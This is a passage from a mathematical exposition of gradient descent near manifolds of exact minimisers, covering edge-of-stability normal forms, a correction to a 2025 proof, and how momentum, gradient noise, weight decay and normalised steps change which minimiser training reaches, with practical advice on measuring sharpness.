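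### Why only one direction oscillates

At a point of F with R = I, each entry of the output has its own normal direction. The critical step size is η = 1, and the first-order multipliers there are:

| Output entry | Curvature at s = 0.71 | Multiplier | Curvature at s = 0.95 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.90 | −0.90 |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.28 | −0.28 |
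| (2, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1.18 | −0.18 |

The error in entry (1, 1) neither grows nor shrinks to first order, while the errors in the other three entries shrink. The same happens in any model whose largest curvature is strictly larger than the rest, because when ηλ is close to 2, a smaller positive curvature λᵢ gives a multiplier 1 − ηλᵢ between −1 and 1.

Let V be the rescaled error in the top direction, y the list of the other q − 1 errors and Λ the matrix of their curvatures. Up to higher-order terms, the normal form is

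w̄ ↦ w̄ − ζV²∇λ

V ↦ (1 − ηλ)V + V³

y ↦ (I − ηΛ)y

where ζ is a positive function of the step size and the foot point. The first two equations are those of the one-output case, and they do not contain y.

This may look surprising, because all normal errors can move the foot point, as the shift formula for small steps shows. The coordinates of the normal form absorb these effects in two ways. First, an oscillation of size v along the top direction u displaces the errors in the other directions. The error in direction eᵢ settles near

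−½v²D³ℓ[u, u, eᵢ]/λᵢ

where the gradient in that direction vanishes, and y measures the deviation from this value. Second, the coordinate w̄ already includes the shift that the remaining deviations will cause before they die out. Starting points with the same w̄ and V but different y approach each other exponentially, so in the long run they behave alike. In dynamical systems theory, the settled values form a centre manifold, and the groups of starting points with the same future form a stable foliation. Both constructions need y to shrink faster than anything else in the system, so they break down where the second-largest curvature reaches the largest.

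### The assumptions and how to check them

The theorem has five assumptions, and each supplies something that the next one needs.

1. **The target is a regular value of f.** M is then a manifold of codimension q. We can test this at a trained solution by checking that the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive. The model must also be infinitely differentiable, which excludes ReLU. For matrix factorisation, the assumption holds if the target has full row rank and no layer is narrower than the output. The product W_L…W₂ must then have full row rank on M, so changes to W₁ alone can move the output in every direction.

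2. **The largest curvature is simple.** It must be strictly larger than the second-largest on some part of M, and F must lie in that part. Where two curvatures meet, the larger one usually has a kink, as |x| does at 0, and ∇λ does not exist. The two largest eigenvalues of K settle the question at any given solution. The identity matrix is a target for which the assumption fails. Its flattest minimisers are the pairs with W₁ orthogonal and W₂ = W₁ᵀ, and all four curvatures equal 2 there.

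3. **The sharpness is Morse–Bott along F.** F must be a manifold of local minima of the sharpness on M, and the second derivative of the sharpness must be positive in every direction of M perpendicular to F. The one-output theorem required a single flattest minimiser with the same second derivative in all directions. The factorisation fails both requirements, since two of its second derivatives are zero and the others are 4 and 8. To check the new assumption, we need a point of F, which means minimising the sharpness over M, and then second derivatives of the sharpness. This is practical for small models or where a formula for F exists.

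4. **The top direction is invariant.** The one-output theorem needed one invariant line, and now the line along u through every point of F must be invariant. In the factorisation, moving along this line increases the two top singular values by the same amount, so the iterates follow the diagonal x = y of the running example. A numerical test is to compute the gradient at several points on the line and look for a component that leaves it. Without a symmetry or a special structure, there is little reason to expect this component to be exactly zero.

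5. **The cubic coefficient is positive and stationary on F.** The coefficient b again determines whether the oscillation restrains itself. At the stability limit, it becomes

b = (η/2)[Σᵢ (D³ℓ[u, u, eᵢ])²/λᵢ − ⅓D⁴ℓ[u, u, u, u]]

where the sum runs over all q normal directions. With one output this reduces to the earlier formula. Every further direction adds a term that is positive or zero, so the displacement of the other errors can only strengthen the restoring effect. Multiplying the bracket by 3 shows that b is positive exactly when Mulayoff and Stich's criterion for a stable two-step cycle holds in the normal directions. Their criterion could not handle tangent directions with zero curvature, but on F the sharpness is stationary, so these directions have no third-derivative term to include.

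In the factorisation, the extra terms are zero and b is 4, as it is at (1, 1) on the hyperbola. For other models, we can estimate b from third and fourth derivatives along u and one linear solve. But MacDonald and Vidal also require the derivative of b along M to be zero at every point of F and for all step sizes near the limit.

A user can therefore check the first two assumptions at a single trained solution, and the sign of b at a known point of F. Because of rounding errors, a numerical check can refute exact invariance or exact stationarity but cannot prove either. MacDonald and Vidal prove all five assumptions for matrix factorisation of any depth, provided that the layers are wide enough and that the target has full row rank and a simple largest singular value. They do not verify the assumptions for a network with nonlinear activations.

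The width condition also has a practical meaning. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar call a linear network "non-filling" if some hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. The product of its weight matrices can't have full rank, so the network can't fit a full-rank target exactly. The loss then has a positive minimum, and the Hessian at that minimum contains residual terms in addition to JᵀJ.

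### What changes in the three regimes

When the step size is below the stability limit at F, the theorem is almost the same as for one output. The run again ends at a minimiser sharper than those in F, unless its foot-point coordinate starts in F, where the sharpness is stationary and nothing pushes the foot point away.

At the limit, the iterates converge to a point of F, and their distance from it shrinks like t^(−1/2). The one-output theorem gave this rate separately for the oscillation and for the foot point, and therefore needed the extra condition a < bλ\*. The new theorem drops the condition because it describes only the combined distance. Its proof follows the quantity

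E = V² + A·d²

where d is the distance from the foot point to F and A is a large constant. Over two steps, E falls by an amount proportional to V²E. The fall could stall if V were much smaller than d, but in that case the excess sharpness makes V grow relative to d. Eventually V² is at least a fixed fraction of E, so E falls by about a constant times E² every two steps. This makes E shrink like 1/t, and distances like t^(−1/2).

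The largest improvement is for step sizes slightly above the limit. For these step sizes, the starting region in the one-output theorem shrinks to nothing as η approaches 2/λ\*, whereas MacDonald and Vidal find a neighbourhood of fixed size that works for all of them.

The argument has three parts. First, while V is small, its multiplier is larger than 1 in absolute value, so the oscillation cannot die out. Second, each step multiplies d by at most 1 minus a constant times V², and because V keeps returning to a noticeable size, d tends to zero. Third, once d is small enough, V² enters a band between about (ηλ\* − 2)/2 and 4(ηλ\* − 2), and from there the iterates converge exponentially to the cycle. They enter the band after finitely many steps, but the theorem gives no bound on how many. The results for all three regimes exclude starting points with V exactly zero, from which the iterates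 contract to a nearby point of M and have no general tendency to approach F.

The point of F that the iterates approach depends on where they start. They move little along F in total, because the part of each step parallel to F is at most of order V²d(|V| + d), and d itself is shrinking. For example, if W₁ = diag(x, s) and W₂ = diag(y, z), every later iterate is also diagonal. The pair (x, y) then follows the running example with target 1, and (s, z) follows the same equations with target ½. At η = 1.01, x and y settle on the same two-step cycle as before if they start near 1. If s and z both start at 0.7, they end near 0.71, but if they start at 0.9 and 0.55, s stays near 0.90. The sharpness is the same at both endpoints, so it doesn't determine which one the iterates approach.

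#### Runs with three layers

MacDonald and Vidal tested the theorems on a product of three 2 × 2 matrices. This model has 12 parameters and four constraints, so M has dimension 8. F has dimension 4. Two of its dimensions come from the angles of the two hidden layers, and two come from the three smaller factors, whose product is fixed. For each regime, they ran five independent trials and plotted the combined size of the normal errors and the distance of the foot point from F.

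- Below the limit, the normal errors first grew, then shrank exponentially, and the runs ended at minimisers sharper than those in F.
- At the limit, both quantities approached straight lines with slope −½ on log-log axes in all five trials.
- Above the limit, all trials converged to a two-step cycle around F at the same exponential rate.

These trials go beyond the earlier five-factor test because the model has several normal directions and a continuum of flattest minimisers. But matrix factorisation satisfies the assumptions exactly, so agreement here gives no information about models that satisfy them only approximately.

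### The error in the 2025 proof

MacDonald and colleagues rescaled the normal error v by √b to give the V³ term in the one-output normal form a coefficient of 1. They cited a standard textbook argument for a system in the single variable v, which treats the foot point as fixed. But b depends on the foot point, which moves by an amount proportional to v² at each step. The scale factor therefore also changes by an amount proportional to v², and multiplying this change by v gives another term of the same order as V³.

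On the hyperbola, we can calculate how much this matters. At the stability limit of the minimiser with imbalance c = x² − y², the rescaling by √b leaves a cubic coefficient of

1 − 7c²/128

instead of 1. At (1, 1), where c is 0, the two agree. At c = 4 the coefficient is only ⅛.

The repair replaces 1/√b with a scale factor ψ that allows for the movement of the foot point. Requiring the cubic coefficient to equal 1 everywhere gives a partial differential equation for φ = ½ψ². For the factorisation at η = 1, along one direction perpendicular to F, it reads to leading order

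k·d·φ′(d) = 16φ(d) − 2

where d is now the signed distance from F and k is the second derivative of the sharpness in that direction. The equation is singular at F, because the factor in front of φ′ vanishes at d = 0. This forces φ(0) = ⅛, which gives ψ = ½ = 1/√b, so on F itself the old scaling was correct.

The solution is hard to continue smoothly away from F. Suppose the right-hand side also contained a term proportional to d. A solution with a linear term would then have to satisfy (k − 16) × slope = constant, which is impossible at k = 16. The solution would instead contain d·log|d|, whose slope is infinite at d = 0. In the factorisation, the larger second derivative rises from 8 without bound along F and passes through 16 near s = 0.91, so the theory can't simply exclude this case. Requiring b to be stationary on F removes the linear term. Quadratic terms can still produce d²·log|d|,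 which has one continuous derivative but not two.

For a single flattest minimiser, the equation is singular at only one point, and existing results solve it. For a whole manifold F, MacDonald and Vidal turn the equation into a search for an invariant surface of an auxiliary dynamical system and prove that such a surface exists. The corrected coordinates are guaranteed to have only one continuous derivative in the foot point and four in the normal errors, whereas the 2025 version was supposed to be analytic.

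This loss of smoothness affects the proof at the critical step size, where MacDonald and colleagues used a theorem about analytic maps. The argument with E replaces that theorem and needs only one derivative. Products of scalar parameters are factorisations into 1 × 1 matrices, so they satisfy the new assumptions, and the convergence results for the hyperbola and the five-factor test still hold.

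### What the theorems leave out

All three theorems are local. They apply to starts near F, which is more restrictive than starts near M, and to step sizes near 2/λ\*. MacDonald and Vidal give no numerical size for either neighbourhood and do not address how training gets from an ordinary initialisation to this region. Their claim is narrower than the title of the 2025 paper suggested. In their view, the results do not explain the phase in which sharpness rises, and they describe training at the edge of stability only at its very end, once the iterates have reached F.

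The theory also does not cover larger steps. The top direction of the factorisation follows the same one-variable map as the diagonal of the running example, so its two-step cycle loses stability at η ≈ 1.236. Longer cycles and chaos can appear beyond that step size, and MacDonald and Vidal leave them as an open problem.

They also ask whether some parts of F generalise better than others, since earlier work has found that flatness alone does not guarantee good performance on new data. Matrix factorisation can't be used to answer this, because every point of M has the same product τ and therefore gives the same output for every input. Answering it requires a model whose exact fits give different outputs away from the training data.

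## How changes to the algorithm alter the rate and the minimiser

With a small constant step size, plain gradient descent approaches M at a rate set by the normal curvatures and stops where it reaches M. Practitioners usually modify it by adding momentum, estimating the gradient from random batches, shrinking the weights slightly at every step, or fixing the length of the step. A modification that has little effect on the rate of approach can still change where on M the run ends.

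### Momentum

Momentum methods carry over a fraction β of the previous step. The heavy-ball method adds it to the gradient step:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + β(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − η∇ℓ(wₜ)

Nesterov's method adds the carried-over step first and evaluates the gradient at the resulting point, wₜ + β(wₜ − wₜ₋₁), instead of at wₜ. On a strongly convex quadratic with condition number κ, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ, while either momentum method needs only about √κ with a suitable β. This improvement is called acceleration.

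#### Why the PL inequality is not enough

The PL inequality alone does not guarantee acceleration. *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions* (Feng and Yuan, 2026) cites a 2023 lower bound by Yue and colleagues for the class of functions that satisfy the PL inequality with constant μ and have an L-Lipschitz gradient. No momentum method can guarantee global convergence on this class in a number of steps proportional to √(L/μ) rather than L/μ.

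The PL inequality bounds the length of the gradient but does not constrain its direction. Momentum adds up gradients from successive steps, which helps only if they point in roughly the same direction. The faster rate returns under strong aiming, which controls the gradient's component along the line to the foot point. It also returns if the loss has two continuous derivatives and the iteration starts close to M, where the loss is almost quadratic in the normal directions. This second result does not contradict the lower bound, because how close the start must be depends on the function.

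#### The proof from strong aiming

Gupta and Wojtowytsch take the first route. They begin with the heavy-ball flow, the continuous path with acceleration −2√μ·ẇ − ∇ℓ(w), where ẇ is the velocity. Write e = w − w̄ for the displacement from the foot point and consider the energy

E = ℓ(w) + ½‖ẇ + √μ·e‖²

Its rate of change is

−√μ[‖ẇ‖² + √μ ẇ·e + ∇ℓ·e] − √μ ẇ·(dw̄/dt) − μ e·(dw̄/dt)

1. The last term is zero, because e is normal to M and the foot point moves along M.
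2. The term before it is never positive. Gupta and Wojtowytsch prove that the foot point never moves against the direction of w, so ẇ·(dw̄/dt) ≥ 0.
3. By strong aiming, ∇ℓ·e is at least ℓ + ½μ‖e‖², which makes the bracket at least E.

E and the bound on the loss therefore fall at least as fast as exp(−√μ t). Under the PL inequality alone, the known rate for a heavy-ball flow is only about μ/(2√L). For μ = 1 and L = 100, this rate is about 0.05, whereas √μ is 1.

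One step of size η covers a time of about √η in the heavy-ball flow, compared with η in gradient flow. Accordingly, Gupta and Wojtowytsch prove that for Nesterov's method with η = 1/L, the bound on the loss is multiplied by 1 − √(μ/L) at each step. When L/μ is 100, this guarantees a millionfold reduction within about 138 steps, whereas the PL bound for gradient descent guarantees it within 1,375.

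The discrete theorem has two further conditions. Negative curvature must not exceed √(μ/η) in size, which is 10 when μ = 1 and η = 0.01. The foot point must also be an affine function of the parameters, so M must be flat, like a line or a plane, which excludes the hyperbola. Gupta and Wojtowytsch call this second condition very restrictive and leave its removal to future work.

#### The best local rate

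Feng and Yuan take the second route and need no condition on the shape of M. They assume only two continuous derivatives and the PL inequality near a minimiser. With μ and λ the smallest and largest normal curvatures, the best parameters for Nesterov's method are

η = 4/(3λ + μ), β = (√(3λ + μ) − 2√μ)/(√(3λ + μ) + 2√μ)

and the distance to the limit shrinks by a factor arbitrarily close to 1 − 2/√(3κ + 1) per step, provided that the start is close enough. This is the best rate for strongly convex quadratics too.

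The proof first uses an energy argument to show that the iterates converge at some linear rate, which may be slow. They therefore settle near a single minimiser, where the errors from linearising the update shrink exponentially, so the linearised update gives the exact rate. For κ = 100, β is 0.79 and the factor is 0.885, compared with 0.980 for gradient descent at its best fixed step size. In the long run, reducing the loss a millionfold takes about 56 steps instead of 345.

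#### Where momentum ends

In a direction tangent to M, the linear approximation has multipliers 1 and β. An iterate at rest stays where it is, and any velocity along M is multiplied by β at each step. An iterate that reaches M with tangential velocity u therefore moves about βu/(1 − β) further along M.

The running example shows how this velocity arises. A step (a, b) changes the imbalance c = x² − y² by 2(xa − yb) + a² − b². The gradient contributes nothing to xa − yb, so without momentum only the squares matter. With momentum, later steps repeat part of each earlier change. Summing all of them for a heavy-ball run that starts at rest gives a total change of

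(1 + β)/(1 − β) · Σ(a² − b²)

For a small normal displacement v₀ from a minimiser with sharpness S, the relative fall in c is then, to leading order,

v₀²[1/S + η(1 + β)²/((1 − β)²(2(1 + β) − ηS))]

At β = 0 this reduces to the earlier formula for gradient descent. For c = 4, v₀ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the fall is 0.23 per cent without momentum, 1.2 per cent with β = 0.9 and 4.2 per cent with β = 0.95. Momentum therefore moves the endpoint further towards (1, 1), even when the step size is far below the stability limit.

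Gupta and Wojtowytsch ran Nesterov's method twice from the same starting point on (x²/2 + 3y² − 1)², whose minimisers form an ellipse. One run took 800 steps of size 0.01 and the other 8,000 steps of size 0.001. In their plots, the loss fell similarly in both runs, but the limits were far apart on the ellipse. The sharpness ranges from 4 at (±1.41, 0) to 24 at (0, ±0.58), so two runs with similar loss curves can end at minimisers with quite different sharpness.

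Momentum also changes which minimisers are stable. For Nesterov's method, the limit on ηλ is 2(1 + β)/(1 + 2β), which falls from 2 at β = 0 towards 4/3 as β approaches 1. For the heavy-ball method, the limit is 2(1 + β), which rises with β. With η = 0.4 in the running example, gradient descent can settle at minimisers with sharpness below 5. With β = 0.9, this threshold falls to 3.4 for Nesterov's method and rises to 9.5 for the heavy-ball method.

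### Gradient noise

Random errors in the gradient can keep the iterates moving after they reach M. The simplest case to calculate is label noise, in which each step adds either δ or −δ to the true label, chosen afresh with equal probability.

#### Slow motion along M

For a model with one output, the drift follows in three steps.

1. The noise moves the normal error v by ηδ√λ in a random direction at every step, while the gradient multiplies it by 1 − ηλ.
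2. The two effects balance when the mean of v² is ηδ²/(2 − ηλ), or about ½ηδ² for small η.
3. An error v moves the foot point by −½ηv²∇λ. On average, this is about −¼η²δ²∇λ per step.

The noise keeps v² positive at any step size, so the foot point keeps drifting towards lower curvature. The mechanism is the same for large steps without noise, where the iterate's oscillation keeps v² positive.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) proves a general version. As η tends to zero, the path over a number of steps proportional to 1/η² converges to a continuous motion on M. For label noise, this motion is gradient flow on the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the normal curvatures. An earlier analysis by Blanc and colleagues was valid for only about η^(−1.6) steps. In that time the iterate moves a distance of order η^0.4, which vanishes in the limit.

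Li and colleagues separate the fast motion from the slow by following the point that gradient flow would reach from the current parameters. The loss gradient cannot change this point, so only the noise moves it. On the hyperbola, c identifies the point, and label noise shrinks c on average by a fraction 2η²δ²/(2 − ηS) per step. With η = δ = 0.1, the normal error at c = 4 almost halves at every step, but c takes about 5,700 steps to fall from 4 to 2.

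With several outputs, minimisers with the same sharpness can have different traces. In the eight-parameter factorisation, all the flattest minimisers have sharpness 2. The trace is 6 at s = 0.71 and 6.36 at s = 0.95, so equal label noise on all outputs favours s = 0.71.

Li and colleagues also study a model in which the position on M affects predictions, unlike in the factorisation. Its output is z·(u² − v²), with the squares taken entry by entry, and the true coefficient vector has only k nonzero entries out of d. For inputs of ±1, lowering the trace amounts to minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients, a standard way to recover a sparse vector. With enough sufficiently small steps, training with label noise finds the true coefficients from a number of examples proportional to k log d. Gradient descent from a very large initialisation, where the model behaves like its linear approximation,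 needs a number of examples proportional to d.

#### Not every kind of noise moves the iterate

*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) extends this analysis to other kinds of noise with variance σ². Some kinds move the iterate along M within about 1/(ησ²) steps, and others within about 1/(η²σ²). For η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, these are about 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

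| Noise | Steps for visible motion along M | Quantity that the drift lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Random shift of the parameters before computing the gradient | 1/(ησ²) | trace of the Hessian |
| Random rescaling of each parameter (Gaussian DropConnect) | 1/(ησ²) | sum of wⱼ² times the curvature along wⱼ |
| Label noise | 1/(η²σ²) | trace of the Hessian |
| Equal random noise in all gradient components | 1/(η²σ²) | product of the normal curvatures, with random motion as well |
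| Random batches | no motion on either scale | none |

For DropConnect, the quantity on the hyperbola is x²y² + y²x², which equals 2 at every minimiser. DropConnect noise therefore causes no drift on the hyperbola on the faster scale, although it does cause drift in other models.

Random batches have no effect on either scale because every example has zero loss, and therefore zero gradient, on M, so every batch gives the correct gradient there. Shalova and colleagues prove this for batches that include each example independently with a fixed probability. Adding such batches to label noise does not change the limiting motion.

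The result concerns small steps, and larger noise can have a different effect. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type. Part II* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) studies a continuous model whose noise variance is proportional to the loss. Below a threshold noise level, any stationary distribution lies entirely on M, and where a run ends probably depends on where it starts. At the threshold or just above it, the process favours flat minimisers. With two normal curvatures, the limiting density on M is inversely proportional to their arithmetic-geometric mean, which is 10 for curvatures 10 and 10, and 26 for curvatures 1 and 100. Under constant noise, the density would be the same in both cases, because it depends on the geometric mean, which is 10 for both pairs. The model assumes a compact M and equal noise in every direction, neither of which is realistic for neural networks.

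#### Noise that favours sharp minimisers

When the labels contain errors that the model cannot fit, batch noise does not vanish at the minimisers. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solve this case for deep linear networks. They replace the random algorithm with an approximating objective, which is the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared length of the batch gradient. As η tends to zero, the minimisers of this objective are the points of the minimum set where the batch gradients fluctuate least. These points have the smallest Hessian trace, and so are the flattest by that measure, only if the label errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every output direction.

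A small case shows why. Take two layers, two uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the identity as the true map, and batches of one example. The problem then reduces to two copies of the hyperbola, one for each output, with first-layer weight pᵢ and second-layer weight 1/pᵢ. If the label errors have variances a₁ and a₂, the mean squared gradient is

(a₁ + a₂)(p₁² + p₂²) + 2(a₁/p₁² + a₂/p₂²)

For equal variances, it is smallest at p₁ = p₂ = 1, the flattest point, where the trace is 8. For variances of 100 and 1, it is smallest at p₁ = 1.19 and p₂ = 0.38, where the trace is 18.7. The trace at the point where it is smallest grows without limit as the variances become more unequal.

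Xu and colleagues also trained ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, varying how unequal the label errors were. More unequal errors led to sharper solutions, and switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the drift towards them. The exact formula comes from solving an objective that approximates the random algorithm, so its accuracy depends on how good that approximation is. But the example refutes the claim that gradient noise always favours flatness. The result of Li and colleagues is consistent with this, because its label noise has equal variance for every output.

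#### Noise and momentum together

Momentum speeds up the slow motion along M that label noise causes. Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, faster*, compare two times for the heavy-ball method when β is close to 1. Errors normal to M settle after about 1/(1 − β) steps, while visible motion along M takes a number of steps proportional to (1 − β)²/η² at a fixed noise level. Raising β shortens the second time but lengthens the first, and the slower process determines the total. The two times are equal when 1 − β is proportional to η^(2/3).

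If β = 0.9 works best at one step size, then under the rule, β = 0.975 should work best at an eighth of that step size. Cowsik and colleagues confirmed the rule on matrix sensing, small networks, and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

Noise limits the benefit of momentum across M. When the noise has constant variance σ², η = 1/L and M is straight, Gupta and Wojtowytsch bound the remaining loss by σ²/√(Lμ) for Nesterov's method and by σ²/(2μ) for stochastic gradient descent. The second bound is five times as large when L/μ is 100. If the noise variance is instead σ² times the squared gradient, which is more realistic near an exact fit, a modified method converges to zero loss. Its bound is multiplied by 1 − √(μ/L)/(1 + σ²) at each step, so strong noise can cancel most of the acceleration.

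### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty ω‖w‖² to the loss, with small ω > 0, which pulls every parameter towards zero. Near M, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to M. It therefore opposes the pull away from M, keeping the iterate close, but barely affects the pull along M. Musat concludes that, for very small steps and very small ω, the parameters follow gradient flow on the norm, restricted to M.

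On the hyperbola, the flow with decay makes c shrink like exp(−4ωt) and ends at x = y = √(1 − 2ω), slightly inside M. With η = 0.1 and ω = 0.001, c halves about every 1,700 steps, and the final loss is 0.000002. This is faster than c shrinks under label noise with δ = 0.1. For small steps, which effect is faster depends on whether 4ω or ηδ² is larger.

In this example, both effects lead towards (1, 1) because the squared norm x² + y² happens to equal the sharpness on M. On the ellipse x²/2 + 3y² = 1 from the momentum runs, the points of smallest norm are (0, ±0.58), where the sharpness is 24. Weight decay therefore moves the parameters to the sharpest minimisers, but only if η is below the stability limit at those points, 2/24 ≈ 0.083.

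The norm of the parameters can matter even when the sharpness is constant. Musat trains the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on one example, 1 + 1 = 2, starting from (−1, 1). The exact fits form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 and are all equally sharp. Within about ten steps the parameters get close to (0, 2), where the model fits the example but cannot add other numbers. Weight decay then moves them over the next few hundred steps to about (1, 1), where the model can add other numbers too. A smaller weight decay coefficient ω keeps the parameters closer to the line but makes the move to (1, 1) take longer.

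Musat uses this to explain grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and performing well on new data. In small ReLU networks trained on modular addition, the updates aligned most closely with the norm-reducing direction along M while test performance was improving. The theorem assumes a smooth network, so it does not formally cover these ReLU networks.

### Normalised steps

Normalised gradient descent uses only the direction of the gradient:

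wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ∇ℓ(wₜ)/‖∇ℓ(wₜ)‖

In normalised gradient descent, every step has length αₜ, however small the gradient is. This is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with step size αₜ/‖∇ℓ‖, which grows without bound near M. No minimiser meets the stability limit, so the iterates keep jumping across M until αₜ shrinks.

Josz (2026) proves in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* that normalised gradient descent can lead to the flattest minimisers. For (xy − 1)², with step sizes αₜ = a/(t + 1)^(1/γ), where γ ≥ 2 and a is sufficiently small, the iterates converge to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) from almost every starting point.

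The imbalance shows why. On either side of M, one step multiplies c by

1 − αₜ²/(x² + y²)

Ordinary gradient descent reduces c by a fraction η²r², which tends to zero with the residual r. Here the reduction does not depend on r. The product of the factors tends to zero exactly when the sum of αₜ² is infinite, which requires γ ≥ 2. (Josz has 4αₜ² instead of αₜ², which does not affect the conclusion.)

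The boundary case is very slow. With a = 0.4 and γ = 2, c falls roughly like t^(−0.08) near (1, 1), so halving it takes about 6,000 times as many steps as the run has already taken. With γ = 4, c falls much faster, roughly like exp(−0.16√t), but the iterates stay farther from M, so the loss falls only like 1/√t instead of 1/t.

In the general theorem, Josz replaces c² with a nonnegative function g. Near every minimiser with g > 0, each step must reduce g by at least a fixed multiple of αₜᵖ for some p. The step sizes αₜ must tend to zero, the sum of the αₜᵖ must be infinite, and ℓ + g must grow without bound far from the origin. The iterates then approach the minimisers where g is zero. Quantities that gradient flow conserves are natural candidates for g, but whether they single out the flattest points depends on the loss.

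One of Josz's examples is (2x² + y² − 1)², whose minimisers form an ellipse. Gradient flow conserves |x|/y², which is zero at the flattest minimisers, (0, ±1), where the sharpness is 8. The minimisers of smallest norm are (±0.71, 0), where the sharpness is 16. On this ellipse, normalised steps therefore lead towards the flattest minimisers and weight decay towards the sharpest.

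## Comparing the predictions with a real training run

The theorems about M assume that training starts close to it. In practice, training starts from random weights, and people usually record only the loss, which can look much the same near M and far from it. To tell where a run is relative to M, we also need the sharpness, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel K, and the averages of successive iterates.

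### Measuring the sharpness

The Hessian H of a large network does not fit in memory, but we can multiply it by a vector u without storing it. The product Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction u. Automatic differentiation computes it with about as much computation as one more gradient.

Power iteration needs only Hessian-vector products. We start with a random unit vector u, replace it by Hu/‖Hu‖ and repeat. Each round shrinks the part of u outside the top eigenvector, and uᵀHu approaches the sharpness. If the second-largest eigenvalue is 95 per cent of the largest, reducing the error in u tenfold takes about 45 rounds. The Lanczos method combines the products from all rounds, so it needs fewer of them and also gives the next few eigenvalues.

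Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can be negative early in training. The length ‖Hu‖ does not show the sign, so it is safer to record uᵀHu. Starting from the previous eigenvector reduces the number of iterations, because this vector usually changes slowly. In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) used only one Hessian-vector product per update and got values similar to those from an eigenvalue solver that needs much more computation.

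Two successive losses already give a lower bound. For a step d = wₜ₊₁ − wₜ, Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives the exact identity

ℓₜ₊₁ − ℓₜ = −‖d‖²(2 − ηρ)/(2η)

where ρ is a weighted average of the curvature in direction d along the step. Solving for ρ gives 2/η + 2(ℓₜ₊₁ − ℓₜ)/‖d‖², and the sharpness must be at least this large somewhere on the step. For the step from (2.025, 0.6) with η = 0.5, ρ is 4.32. This is above 2/η = 4, so the loss rises. The sharpness at the starting point is 4.58.

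### Estimating the slowest rate on a subset

For 100 images with ten outputs each, K is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and takes 8 megabytes in double precision. The Jacobian takes about 5 gigabytes for a network with 657,000 parameters, but we can process the parameters in blocks and add up the results. If the loss is an average over the N examples in the full training set, we must also divide K by N.

The smallest eigenvalue on a subset is only an upper bound on μ, so we should compute it for 50, 100 and 200 images to see whether it is still falling. We can then compare it with the estimate of μ from two late losses. If the losses give 0.02, a subset value of 0.1 is compatible with that estimate, because the full kernel can have smaller eigenvalues. A subset value of 0.01 would instead mean that steeper directions still dominate the loss and the run will slow down further.

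### Separating the oscillation from the drift

When gradient descent jumps back and forth across M, measurements at single iterates mix the oscillation with the slow movement underneath. The average of two successive iterates removes most of the oscillation, and half the length of the step between them, ½η‖∇ℓ‖, estimates its size. The two-step cycle of the running example at η = 1.01 shows the difference:

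| Point | Residual xy − 1 | Loss | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.046, 1.046) | 0.094 | 0.0044 | 2.31 |
| (0.947, 0.947) | −0.104 | 0.0054 | 1.70 |
| Average, (0.996, 0.996) | −0.007 | 0.00003 | 2.00 |

The loss at the average of the two iterates is about 180 times lower than along the cycle. Marion estimates the loss along the cycle by adding ½a²λ to the loss at the average, where a is half the distance between the iterates. Here this gives 0.0049, which is also the mean of the losses at the two iterates.

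The angle between successive gradients shows whether a run is oscillating. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, track the cosine of this angle, which is close to 1 while training follows gradient flow and close to −1 when each step reverses the last. Litman's corresponding quantity is the two-step displacement wₜ₊₂ − wₜ, which is zero on a two-step cycle.

### Reading the pattern

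These measurements separate cases that can look alike on a loss curve:

| Loss | Successive gradients | Other signs | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls exponentially | aligned or opposed | ηλ settles below 2 | convergence to a minimiser within the stability limit |
| Falls like 1/t | opposed | ηλ approaches 2 | step size at the limit of the flattest minimisers |
| Falls like t⁻² or t⁻³ | aligned | smallest eigenvalue of K keeps falling | degenerate minimiser |
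| Alternates between two positive values | opposed | wₜ₊₂ is close to wₜ | two-step cycle around a flattest minimiser |
| Falls unevenly for a long time | often opposed | ηλ hovers around 2 | edge of stability, possibly far from M |

Few runs use exactly the critical step size, but a run just below it also follows the 1/t law at first. In the normal form, each step shrinks the oscillation by a fraction of about (2 − ηλ) + V². The decay becomes exponential once V² is smaller than 2 − ηλ.

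The table assumes full-batch gradient descent without momentum, a loss close to zero and a single direction at the limit. If any of these conditions fails, the same measurements can lead to wrong conclusions.

**The loss is not yet near zero.** Away from M, the Hessian contains residual terms as well as JᵀJ. At (2.025, 0.6) the largest eigenvalue is 4.58 for the Hessian and 4.46 for K, while the sharpness at the nearest minimiser is 4.25. The stability limit for η = 0.45 is 4.44, so the measured sharpness suggests that the nearest minimiser is unstable when it is stable. Comparing the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and K shows how much the residual terms matter.

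**Several eigenvalues are at the limit.** The oscillation then spreads over several directions, and power iteration converges slowly. Marion observed that the sharpness settles somewhat above 2/η. The normal form for many outputs does not apply, because it requires a single largest curvature. Tracking the top three eigenvalues, rather than only the largest, shows when this happens.

**The loss is cross-entropy.** An overparametrised model then usually has no manifold of minimisers M, and the sharpness can fall because the outputs grow. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the output z falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.0066 at z = 5. In Marion's cross-entropy runs the sharpness eventually dropped below 2/η, but such a drop is not evidence of a drift towards a flatter exact fit.

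### The 2021 experiments

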